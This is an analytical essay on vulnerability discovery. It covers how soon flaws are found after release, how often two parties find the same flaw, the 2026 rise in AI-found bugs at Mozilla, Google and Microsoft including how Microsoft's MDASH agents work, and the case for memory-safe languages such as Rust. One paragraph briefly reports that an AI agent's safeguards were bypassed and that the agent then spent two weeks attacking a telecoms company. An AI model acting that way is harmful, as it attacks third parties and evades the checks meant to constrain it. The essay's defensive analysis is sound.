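Ordinary bug reports usually peak soon after a release, when many people start using the new version. Vulnerability reports often start more slowly. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 versions of 38 popular products. They compared the time from release to the first public report of an exploitable flaw with the time from the first report to the second.

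The first interval was longer than the second for 431 versions, or 62%. If reports arrived at random at a steady rate, it would be longer for about half. The median wait for the first report was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54.

In 77% of cases, the first flaw people found was also in an earlier version, where they had missed it. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers need time to become familiar with a product, and that early on this matters more than code quality. As support, they report that the ratio was nearly twice as high when the first flaw was new as when it came from older code, which attackers had already had time to study.

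The effect is less certain than it looks from these numbers. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the new version came out. Including those flaws cuts the median wait to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, so the first interval is no longer than the next. Many of the 700 versions were also minor updates of the same products and shared flaws. And if researchers publish flaws in batches, that alone would make the first interval look long, because the gaps within a batch are short, while a release date can fall anywhere between batches.

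Still, a vendor should not judge its security work by the first few months after release. Windows Vista's lead over XP shrank, as one might expect if researchers needed time to learn the new system.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rescorla's estimate of p depends on people finding flaws in random order. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, p can be far higher for the flaws that people find.

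Suppose a product has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and a given searcher has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. A vendor's team would find about 50 easy flaws and 18 hard ones, or 6.8% of the total. Under the random-order assumption, an equally capable attacker would have a 6.8% chance of finding any one of those 68. The attacker's average chance is actually 37%, because most of the flaws the team found were easy.

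Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured rediscovery directly. They examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported. The overall rate was 12.7%, but it differed between products:

- In Chrome, 195 of 1,798 flaws had more than one finder, or 10.8%.
- In Firefox, the rate was 14%.
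- In Android, it was 77 of 352, or 21.9%.
- In OpenSSL, only 2 of 57 had more than one finder.

These figures are revised. The original rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher, partly because Herr and colleagues had included duplicate reports generated by Google's fuzzing system. The revised count includes a flaw found by both Google's fuzzers and an outsider, but not one that the fuzzers reported twice.

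Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, studied a small private collection of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that somebody knows about before the vendor has a fix. According to Herr and colleagues, RAND found that other people discovered and publicised 5.76% of them within a year, and under 1% within 90 days. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes RAND's estimate that an average of 6.9 years pass between a zero-day's private discovery and its public disclosure. At a constant yearly rate, that average would require about 13% to become public each year. This is more than 5.76%, so the risk may have varied with age, or some flaws may have become public in other ways.

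The two groups measured different events. In Herr and colleagues' data, both finders report the flaw to the vendor, usually before a fix is public. Once the fix is public, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. A flaw fixed in two months therefore had only two months for a second report, and the rate of second reports over a full year could have been higher. RAND counted private flaws that became public, so it could not have known if a second attacker found one and kept it secret.

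The flaws probably differed too. People who build attacks have reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find, while anyone with a common fuzzer can report an easy one. Searchers who use the same tools at the same time will also find many of the same flaws. This fits the finding that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Quick fixes would also make late rediscoveries rare, though.

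A vendor most needs to know the chance that an attacker would find a flaw that its own team has found, and neither figure measures this. Reports to vendors come mostly from people who want flaws fixed, and RAND's collection omits the flaws that vendors found first.

### How much protection does a fix give?

Fixing a flaw makes users safer only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. If attackers would find 5.76% of flaws within a year, fixing 100 flaws stops them from finding about six that year. At Android's rate of 21.9%, it stops them from finding about 22. Flaws stay in code for a long time, so even at 5.76% a year, attackers would find about 45 of the 100 within ten years if nobody fixed them.

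Denying attackers a flaw protects users only if the attackers can't easily find another. Suppose one flaw is enough for an attack, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each of the flaws in a product:

| Flaws in the product | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 50 | 92.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% |

Fixing the first 50 flaws lowers the attacker's chance of success by only 7 percentage points, while fixing the next 40 lowers it by 52. If a vendor's developers add flaws as fast as its testers remove them, the number remaining never falls far enough for fixes to have that larger effect.

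## What happens to the counts when search tools improve suddenly?

When a much better search tool becomes available, people first run it on existing code, so at first it mostly finds flaws that earlier work missed. AI models became such a tool in 2026, and the number of vulnerabilities that Mozilla, Google and Microsoft fixed each month rose roughly tenfold. Their earlier work had evidently left far more flaws than the old counts suggested. There is little sign that attackers had been using many of these flaws, although they need only a few to do harm.

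### From fuzzing to AI

Fuzzing had produced similar jumps in the 2010s, one project at a time. The surge in discoveries after a project joined OSS-Fuzz soon faded, mostly because the fuzzer was running out of flaws it could find. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that some code is hard to fuzz, and that the best security researchers reason through source code to find flaws that fuzzers can't. Few people have that skill, and the work is slow.

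Mozilla had tried using AI models such as GPT-4 to find vulnerabilities, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. That changed in early 2026, when the models improved and Mozilla built software that let them test suspected bugs. The software gives a model one file, a statement that the code contains a bug, and instructions to write a test that triggers it. The model runs the test and discards the suspected bug if the test fails to trigger it. Many copies work in parallel, and Mozilla checks their reports against bugs it already knows about.

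In 2025 Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox. It fixed 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April:

| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic (fixed in Firefox 150) | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (fixed in other releases) | about 37 |
| Other AI models run by Mozilla | about 37 |
| Mozilla's fuzzing and other older methods | about 37 |
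| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

These figures count individual bugs, so Mozilla's grouping of bugs under one CVE doesn't affect them. Mozilla's AI searches found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or 82%. The other 78 are still about three times the monthly total for 2025, perhaps because some outsiders were using AI too.

An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, two versions before. The newer model was better at finding flaws, but Mozilla had since built its own search software, so the model doesn't account for all of the twelvefold increase.

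Chrome's numbers rose almost as steeply. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, compared with fewer than 47 in the earlier ones. Google searches the same code several times, partly because a model may find different flaws on each run.

Microsoft's increase came slightly later. The figures up to September in this table are from Coker (2026), in *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September*. October's is from Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, and November's from Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, whose title overlooks October:

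| Scheduled release in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|
| April | 164 |
| May | 120 |
| June | 200 |
| July | 570 |
| August | 400 |
| September | 974 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,235 |

By most counts, 2020 was the first year in which Microsoft fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. It fixed more than 1,000 in October 2026 alone, and again in November.

Krebs on Security (2026) gives 570 flaws for July, while The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) gives 622. Flaws in Chromium can't explain the whole gap, because Zero Day Initiative's similar count left them out. The difference of about 10% matters little next to the sevenfold rise since June.

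Microsoft doesn't appear to have inflated its numbers by fixing more trivial flaws. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, written as its AI search began to contribute to the counts, the company said it had not changed its criteria for deciding which flaws need a fix. Comparisons with the 2000s are less reliable because Microsoft didn't assign CVEs back then to many flaws it found itself.

The size of each vendor's jump is a poor measure of how good its code was, because it also depends on how hard the vendor searched. Oracle, whose products have a quite different history, fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. A vendor with worse code that hadn't yet tried AI search would have had no jump.

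### What earlier methods had missed

Some of the new finds were in heavily tested code. One Firefox flaw was in the part of the JavaScript engine that translates web pages' code into machine code. Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had both fuzzed that part extensively. Another flaw was in the code for HTML tables, where a cell can be set to extend to the last row. If a page used this setting and then added more than 65,535 rows, the row count no longer fitted in the 16 bits set aside for it. A tiny test triggers this flaw, but fuzzers had missed it for years.

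Other flaws were hard to find by fuzzing because they look wrong only to someone who asks which parts of the program should trust each other. Firefox's sandboxed process for web pages could send any image to the privileged main process, which would decode it. That is harmless unless the decoder also has a flaw, in which case an attacker could combine the two to escape the sandbox. In Chrome, the flaw that went unnoticed for 13 years let a compromised page process make the browser read files on the user's computer.

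Microsoft reported that AI models were finding more flaws, mostly of well-understood types, in code its engineers had already studied closely. In September it fixed a buffer overrun, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in the Windows DNS server, which looks up internet addresses. Microsoft's SDL had targeted buffer overruns since 2004. That work may have removed a great many of them, but not all, even from software that attackers can reach over a network.

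### How MDASH works

Microsoft's main AI search system is called MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness. It divides the work among more than 100 specialised agents, which run on several AI models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes five stages:

1. The system indexes the source code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in.
2. Auditor agents read the code along those routes and report possible flaws, with their evidence.
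3. Other agents argue for and against each report. If they can't refute it, the system treats it as more credible.
4. The system merges reports that describe the same flaw.
5. Where possible, it builds an input that triggers the flaw and runs it to prove that the flaw is real.

Microsoft gives the example of a flaw in the Windows service that sets up encrypted connections. When the service reassembled a message that had arrived in pieces, it copied a record containing a pointer to memory, but not the memory itself. Two parts of the program then held the same pointer, and both freed the memory. On computers configured to accept such connections, an attacker could trigger this with two network packets and no password, and potentially take control. The mistake spanned six source files. The best evidence for it was a similar copy in one of those files, which was followed by the missing step.

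MDASH found 16 of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's May release, four of them critical. In July, Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) described running it across Windows on dedicated cloud infrastructure and warned customers to expect larger updates.

### Testing a new tool on old flaws

Microsoft also tested MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see if it would find flaws that people had reported over five years and Microsoft had since fixed. It found 27 of 28 flaws (96%) in clfs.sys, which manages log files, and all 7 in tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic. With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be as low as 82% for clfs.sys and 59% for tcpip.sys.

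These results are good evidence that an automated search could find the flaws. If Microsoft had owned such a system five years earlier, it could probably have fixed most of them before outsiders reported them.

The test may overstate MDASH's ability, however, because Microsoft knew a lot about these flaws when it built the system. Its engineers designed the agents after studying past CVEs and their fixes. They also wrote an add-on for clfs.sys that can construct log files to trigger flaws in that driver, and Microsoft credits the add-on with part of the 96%. The AI models may also have learned about some of the flaws from public accounts. To rule this out, Microsoft tried MDASH on a private driver in which its staff had planted 21 flaws. MDASH found all 21 with no false alarms, but flaws planted for an interview exercise may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

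A more basic problem is that people had already found the 35 old flaws, so a high score on them doesn't show what share of undiscovered flaws MDASH would catch. Microsoft itself warns that the result doesn't predict how well the system will do on the next flaws in clfs.sys.

The 96% score also doesn't show how many flaws the earlier searches had missed. To work that out, we would need to know how many other genuine flaws MDASH found in the old code. Suppose it found 27 of the 28 known flaws in clfs.sys, which gives a score of 96%. If it found 30 genuine flaws in total, people would already have found 90% of the flaws it could detect. If it found 270, they would have found only 10%.

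MDASH scored 88% on CyberGym, a public test with 1,507 known flaws from projects in OSS-Fuzz. The test supplies a description of each flaw, so it mostly measures whether a system can reproduce a flaw that somebody has already found.

### Did the earlier work remove the flaws that mattered?

The jump in 2026 doesn't prove that earlier security work failed, because nobody knows how many flaws that work prevented or removed. If Google's work had prevented or removed 10,000 flaws before Chrome 149, the 1,072 fixed in two versions would be about 10% of the combined total. If it had dealt with only 500, they would be 68%.

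The earlier work may also have dealt with the most dangerous flaws and left those that attackers could not easily find or use. Microsoft's releases give some support for this:

| Release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Rated critical | Exploited before the fix, as far as Microsoft knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 570 | almost 60 | 2 |
| September | 974 | 119 | 2 |
| November | 1,235 | 66 | 1 |

Many of these flaws had probably been in Windows and Office for years, yet almost none had turned up in a detected attack. An attacker who has one working method has little reason to look for another. If attackers need about two new flaws a month, they will use that many whether the products contain 500 or 5,000. The number of exploited flaws therefore depends on attackers' needs as well as on how many usable flaws exist.

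Figures for the whole industry follow the same pattern. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks. In the first half of 2026, the number of published CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose only 10%, to 495. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI.

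Garrity considers this 1.3% close to the 1.4% rate for all vulnerabilities, but the two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of AI-found flaws that attackers had exploited so far. The 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws (495, including some published in earlier years) divided by the number of CVEs published in the half-year. The share of that half-year's CVEs that attackers had exploited must be between about 0.6%, which counts only the 200 or so exploited within 31 days, and 1.4%. Attackers may therefore have exploited AI-found flaws up to twice as often as others, although 14 cases are too few to be sure.

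That number will also grow, because the largest AI searches began in April and May, and half of the exploited flaws were not known to be exploited until more than 80 days after publication. The median was 120 days in 2025, so attackers, or the people who detect them, were getting faster. VulnCheck's totals are also a poor guide to Windows and the big browsers, because a third of the exploited flaws were in systems for managing websites, particularly WordPress plug-ins.

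Stronger evidence suggests that the remaining flaws are not mostly harmless. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told Krebs on Security that Claude Mythos Preview had produced working demonstration attacks for 13 of 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), an OpenAI model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control. Many flaws that seemed safe to leave were probably safe only because few people had the time or skill to exploit them.

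Attackers can use AI in the same way on flaws that vendors have just fixed. According to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), Mozilla found signs that the AI model GLM 5.3 could use a published Firefox fix to work out an attack on older versions. Fixing hundreds of flaws a month therefore gives attackers hundreds of hints for attacking anyone who is slow to update.

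Reports of attacks carried out by AI also became more common in the autumn of 2026. In November, the magazine that published Muncaster's article reported that somebody had bypassed an AI agent's safeguards and that the agent had spent two weeks attacking a European telecoms company. Such attacks don't necessarily involve new vulnerabilities, since stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws often work. The reports are therefore evidence that attackers can now do more work, but weaker evidence that they have begun to use flaws that earlier testing missed.

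Some earlier work did hold up against AI. In JavaScript, objects inherit properties from shared templates called prototypes. Over several years, researchers had reported ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by altering the prototypes in the privileged main process. Mozilla eventually stopped fixing these one at a time and froze the prototypes by default, which blocked a whole family of attacks. The designers of this change probably did not have AI models in mind, but when Mozilla's engineers read the logs of the 2026 searches, they saw that the models had tried this kind of escape many times and failed.

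Mozilla's layers of protection also reduced the harm from the flaws the models found. When searching for sandbox escapes, a model could assume that an attacker had already taken over the sandboxed process, but a real attacker would need a separate flaw to do that. The models still found several escapes, including a gap in the technology Firefox uses to confine outside libraries.

The most likely explanation is that the earlier programmes removed many easy flaws and made the rest harder to exploit, but left many familiar mistakes in the code. This protected software well when an expert needed months to find and exploit a flaw, but it protects less now that a model can do much of that work.

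### Are the flaws running out?

In April 2026 Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that developers would finally be able to find them all. It argued that Claude Mythos Preview could find every type of flaw that people could, and had found none that an elite researcher could not have found. People design browsers in separate parts to keep them understandable, which limits how complicated the flaws can be. A machine that searches as well as the best researchers, and much more cheaply, should therefore be able to find every flaw.

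The step from finding every type of flaw to finding every flaw is weak. A model that can recognise a type of mistake may still miss some instances of it, and if the logarithmic cost law applies to AI as it does to fuzzing, the last few flaws will take far more searching than the first few hundred. Mozilla also mentions in a footnote that developers may use AI to write code too complex for people to understand, in which case the difficulty of finding flaws could grow as fast as the tools improve.

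If undiscovered vulnerabilities were running out, the number of fixes should fall while the search continued. Firefox shows some signs of this. Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reports 76 vulnerabilities for the release in late September. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports 167 for Firefox 159 on October 27, and 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026) reports 99 for Firefox 160 two weeks later. The last two total 266 in about four weeks, which is 37% below April's total but still roughly ten times the monthly rate in 2025.

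Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug it finds instead of grouping them (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). This makes the recent CVE counts comparable with April's count of bugs, but not with earlier CVE counts. April's total also included fixes in minor updates between the main versions, which the count of 266 excludes, so the real fall was probably smaller than 37%.

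Even if the fall is real, a very large number of vulnerabilities could remain. The count fell from 423 to 266 in about seven months, or roughly 6% a month. If that rate continued and developers added no new flaws, Mozilla would have about 4,000 more to fix. This is a rough illustration, since it relies on two data points and ignores changes in the search.

The flaws also remained about as serious. Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 in Firefox 159 (65%) as high severity, compared with 66% of the 271 that Claude Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150.

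In November, after Mozilla had been searching with AI for most of the year, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) had already credited an OpenAI researcher with several flaws in the JavaScript engine. Some of these may have been in new code. But the finds suggest that each model, like fuzzing before it, stops finding flaws while others remain in the code.

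Chrome's later figures are harder to interpret because Google had been moving to smaller, more frequent updates, so a single update no longer represented a month's work. Google fixed more than 900 flaws in June, according to an estimate by Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* that updates to the two browsers in late September fixed just over 100 in total, 76 of them in Firefox. One Chrome update in late October fixed 52.

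Microsoft's total fell by 13% from October to November, but this means little, because it had also fallen by 30% in August before more than doubling in September. The number of critical flaws fell from 119 in September to 66 in November, even though the total rose between those two months, so the critical share dropped from 12% to 5%. This could mean that the worst flaws were running out. Microsoft had started with the most exposed parts of Windows, such as the network code, so it may instead have moved on to parts where a flaw does less damage.

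Monthly totals also depend on how fast developers can fix flaws. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's fixes that spring, and the company described long days. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to search important software for flaws, but only 126 had become published CVEs by the time of Garrity's report. Some of the rest may not be real flaws, and others are presumably waiting for somebody to check or fix them. With such a backlog, the number of fixes can stay level, or fall because engineers are tired, regardless of changes in the supply of flaws.

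The ages of the flaws would be a better test, since more of the flaws found should be in recent code as the old ones run out. Google's automated system for handling bug reports already records when each flaw entered Chrome, so the company could publish the median age of the flaws found in each month since the AI searches began.

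## Do memory-safe languages cut vulnerabilities more than bug hunting?

A memory-safe language rules out most memory errors. For new code, switching to one appears to prevent far more of these errors than testing does. Google began moving Android's new code to such languages around 2019, and memory errors fell from 76% of the system's vulnerabilities that year to under 20% in 2025. The languages probably account for much of this drop, but Android improved faster than they alone can explain. They also don't prevent other kinds of mistakes or fix flaws in old code, which AI has made easier to find.

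### Two kinds of memory error

Most operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++, which let a program read or write at almost any memory address. So the programmer has to make sure the address is right.

Use after free is a common error. Suppose a browser keeps a record for each open tab, and two parts of the browser hold the record's address. When the user closes the tab, one part frees the memory, but the other keeps the old address. If the browser then stores text from a web page in the same place, the second part will treat that text as the tab's record. An attacker who chooses the text carefully may be able to take control of the browser.

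The other is reading or writing out of bounds. Suppose a program receives a message labelled as 500 bytes long that contains only 20. If the program sends 500 bytes back without checking the actual length, the reply includes 480 bytes of whatever came next in memory, which could include passwords. Writing past the end is usually worse, because it can overwrite data the program relies on.

Rust prevents use after free by giving every value one owner. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, but the compiler, which translates the code into a form the computer can run, checks that nobody uses a borrowed value after the owner has freed it. It rejects this program:

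```
let tab = String::from("News");
let title = &tab;        // borrow the value
drop(tab);               // free it
println!("{}", title);   // try to use it again
```

A C++ compiler would normally accept the equivalent.

The compiler can't rule out most out-of-bounds errors in advance, because the length of the data is often unknown until the program runs. Rust stores the length with the data, and the compiler adds a check wherever it can't prove that an access is safe. If the check fails, the program stops before an attacker can read or overwrite memory outside the data, though the user may lose work.

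In 2019 Microsoft said that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors, and in 2020 Chrome's team reported the same share for Chrome's serious flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, puts the share at 33% for 13 large US organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, between January 2024 and March 2026. But that figure covers flaws of every severity in every kind of product, so it doesn't show that memory errors now make up a smaller share of the serious flaws in Windows or Chrome.

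### Android's record

Android's developers left most of the old C and C++ in place and wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. At first these were mainly Java and Kotlin, which don't suit the lowest levels of an operating system. Android 12 added support for Rust in 2021, and a year later Rust made up 21% of the new low-level code in Android 13. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's developers added slightly more Rust than C++.

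The figures in this table come from Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, except for the last column, which follows from the other two:

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |
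| 2025 | not given | under 20% | not given |

Between 2019 and 2022, the annual number of memory errors fell by 138, but the number of other vulnerabilities rose by about 80, offsetting more than half of the improvement. That number may have risen because researchers turned to other kinds of flaw as memory errors became scarcer, or because developers introduced more of these other flaws. Google describes the total number of vulnerabilities as fairly steady over those years, at around 20 a month.

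Users gained much more than the total shows, because memory errors tend to be the most dangerous flaws. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. A memory error can give an attacker everything the program has access to, while a mistake in a permission check usually exposes one kind of information, and only to an app already on the phone.

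Android's more recent monthly totals vary too much to continue the series. CyberScoop reports peaks of 120 vulnerabilities in September 2025 and 107 that December, and quotes Google as saying that it fixes the highest-risk flaws first. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) gives a total of 25 for that month, and *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives 216 for November. These totals include flaws in chip makers' code and don't separate out memory errors.

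The totals may also omit some flaws. *justafewbugs* (Li-Yates, 2026), an independent researcher's account of 95 reports to Google, describes eight bugs that Google fixed after closing the reports as duplicates or as not being vulnerabilities.

Memory-safety errors still occur. The most prominent flaw in the November release was an out-of-bounds write in a C++ file, which could let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its owner.

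### Why the language of new code matters most

Google's case for leaving old code alone rests on the idea that flaws become rarer as code ages, because people keep finding and fixing them. If every flaw has the same chance of discovery each year, the density of flaws in code of age a is

density(a) = density(0) × e^(−a/L)

where L is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google uses 2.5 years for Android and Chrome, which makes five-year-old code 7.4 times cleaner than new code. With the average of about 4.1 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in open-source projects, it is 3.4 times cleaner.

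In Google's own simulation, the amount of code doubles every six years, and developers take ten years to switch new code to memory-safe languages. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities ends up falling sharply even though the product contains more unsafe code than at the start. A simpler version makes the reason easier to see. Suppose that:

- a product has 250 latent memory flaws, and people find and fix 40% of them each year, so that the average flaw lasts 2.5 years;
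- developers have been adding 100 a year, which kept the number level;
- they now switch new code to a memory-safe language in five equal steps;
- nobody rewrites any old code.

| Year | New memory flaws added | Memory flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 92 |
| 3 | 40 | 79 |
| 4 | 20 | 64 |
| 5 | 0 | 46 |
| 6 | 0 | 28 |

By the sixth year, discoveries have fallen by 72% even though all the old unsafe code is still there, because people have already found most of the old flaws and developers have stopped adding new ones.

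If the first year stands for 2019, this model predicts that memory-safety vulnerabilities fall by 36% by 2022 and 72% by 2024. Android's fell by 62% and 84%, even though Android switched languages more slowly than the model assumes. By the model's fourth year, developers add 80% fewer of these vulnerabilities than before, whereas Android 13 was the first version with most of its new code in memory-safe languages. Unless vulnerabilities in Android last much less than 2.5 years, something besides the new languages must have reduced them.

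### What else changed?

Google lists several other measures from the same period. Android adopted Scudo, a memory allocator that makes many memory errors harder to exploit, and tools that detect such errors during testing and on users' phones. Google also fuzzed more of the old code, which would have left fewer flaws to find in later years. Google later acknowledged that Android did better than the simulation, possibly because of this work on unsafe code.

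Google argues that these measures can't explain most of the change, because other projects adopted them without a similar fall in the share of memory errors. It doesn't name those projects, but Chrome's history supports the argument. In 2020, after more than eight years of large-scale fuzzing, Chrome's developers reported that memory errors still made up about 70% of the browser's serious flaws.

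Comparing Rust with C and C++ inside Android gives better evidence than the yearly totals, because the same company tests all the code and decides what to report. Vander Stoep reports about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++, and 0.2 per million lines of Rust, or one in about 5 million lines. Taken literally, these figures make Rust's rate 5,000 times lower, though Google claims only "more than 1000x".

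The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 flaws per million lines. The Rust code is also young, so people may have found only a third to a half of the flaws they will eventually find in it. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap.

The figure for C and C++ is more doubtful. Google's earlier post gave a density above 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines for "many" components, such as those for media and Bluetooth. These handle untrusted data and have an especially bad record. If Android had 10 million lines of C and C++ at that density, that code would have produced 10,000 vulnerabilities, about 45 years' worth at the 2019 rate. The average for all of Android's C and C++ is therefore probably much lower. Even if it were only 50 per million lines, Rust's rate would be 250 times lower.

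### Do people search Rust code as hard?

Rust code would also look safer if fewer people were looking for flaws in it. Researchers have far more experience with C++, and most of their tools were made for it. But some of Android's Rust is in components that attackers care about, including the one that stores encryption keys.

Data from OSS-Fuzz suggest that testing finds plenty of mistakes in Rust code. *Does Programming Language Matter?* compares 35 Rust projects with 264 in C++ and 78 in C. Its totals work out to 5.7 bugs per 100 fuzzing builds for Rust, 8.0 for C++ and 3.8 for C. Under 10% of the Rust bugs were vulnerabilities, although those tended to be severe. We would expect such a low share if Rust's checks turn many potential vulnerabilities into ordinary crashes. The comparison leaves out projects with fewer than ten bugs and doesn't cover Android's own code, so it can't settle the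 question.

### What Rust leaves behind

An operating system sometimes has to use memory in ways that the compiler can't check, for example to control hardware. Rust allows this inside blocks that the programmer marks as "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines. If those lines had memory-safety vulnerabilities at the rate Google gives for C and C++, they would contain 200, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks keep most of Rust's other checks, and that reviewers read them with extra care because they are short and clearly marked.

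The one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was an out-of-bounds error in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library. Google fixed it before any public release. Scudo would have prevented attackers from exploiting the flaw anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of data with forbidden memory, and a program that accesses this memory crashes. That crash helped Google's engineers find the error, but the crash reports didn't make the cause clear, which slowed them down.

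*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory error that Anthropic's AI model found in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Such a monitor keeps several operating systems apart on one computer. It needs some unsafe operations, and the error was in one of them. The error could let a hostile operating system write outside its own memory.

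Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic errors either. A program without memory errors can still fail to ask for a password. Stopping a program can also do harm. One of the critical flaws that Google fixed in November 2026, in a Java function that reads a special type of text message, could let an attacker remotely disable part of a phone. A few days earlier, a researcher had shown that a single malformed message could crash the phone app through a bug in the same function, cutting off any call in progress, including an emergency call. The Hacker News could not confirm that the two bugs are the same.

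### Does AI undermine the case for leaving old code alone?

The AI searches of 2026 found flaws that had been in Chrome for 13 years and in Firefox for 15 and 20. A few flaws this old are consistent with Google's formula. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about one flaw in 400 would last 15 years, and Firefox's developers have surely written thousands of flaws. Mozilla also picked its examples to show a range of bugs, so they are weak evidence of the typical age. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that a flaw's age is a poor guide to its severity or to how hard it was to find, and that somebody may have known about it privately for years.

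A more serious problem is that the formula gives every flaw the same chance of discovery, though some are far harder to find than others. Researchers can measure the lifetimes only of flaws that someone has found, so the average leaves out the ones hardest to find.

Suppose a piece of code starts with 100 easy flaws that last two years on average and 100 hard ones that last 50. After ten years, people have found 99 of the easy flaws and 18 of the hard ones. The average lifetime of the flaws they found is about 2.4 years, close to Google's figure. Putting that average into the formula gives an estimate of 3 flaws left, but 83 remain. If a new tool makes the hard flaws easy to find, the ten-year-old code will look much worse than expected.

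New code of the same kind would still have all 200 flaws, but that would be only 2.4 times as many as the old code, instead of 67 times as many. AI therefore weakens Google's case for leaving old C and C++ code alone much more than its case for writing new code in Rust.

Memory errors are also especially easy for AI to find. Mosk explains that they often crash the program or trigger an automatic memory checker, so a model can check whether a suspected error is real with almost no effort. Memory errors made up 36% of the vulnerabilities published from January 2024 to September 2026 by organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and 33% of those published before April 2026. The share must therefore have risen once the AI searches were under way, although a change in which organisations published most could also have contributed.

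### Making Chrome's C++ safer

Most of Chrome is still C++, and rewriting it would take many years, so Google is also making the existing code harder to exploit. One measure is MiraclePtr, a replacement for ordinary pointers, which are variables that hold a memory address. If the program frees some memory while a MiraclePtr still refers to it, Chrome keeps that memory out of use until the pointer is gone. The programmer's mistake remains, but an attacker can no longer fill the memory with something else. Google says this has greatly reduced use-after-free bugs. It is now introducing a related technique, MiracleObject, which it hopes will neutralise up to 90% of these bugs on the main thread of Chrome's graphics process, with some loss of speed.

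For out-of-bounds errors, Chrome's developers are replacing pointers with spans, which also store the data's length so that the program can check each access, as in Rust. By July 2026, 97% of Chrome's first-party code compiled cleanly under strict warnings about unsafe buffers. That is a share of the code, so it doesn't mean that 97% of out-of-bounds flaws are gone. It also excludes the outside components that Google ships with Chrome, though the company is extending the work to several graphics libraries. (Apple has taken another route and built memory checks into the iPhone's chips.)

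Google expects runtime protections to bring diminishing returns within a few years. Runtime checks take time whenever they run, whereas the compiler does most of Rust's checking once, before release. Chrome's developers also follow the Rule of Two. Code may handle untrusted data, be written in an unsafe language, or run with high privileges, but it must not do all three. Any C++ that reads data from the web therefore has to run in a sandbox, however many checks it contains, and sandboxes use memory and slow the browser down.

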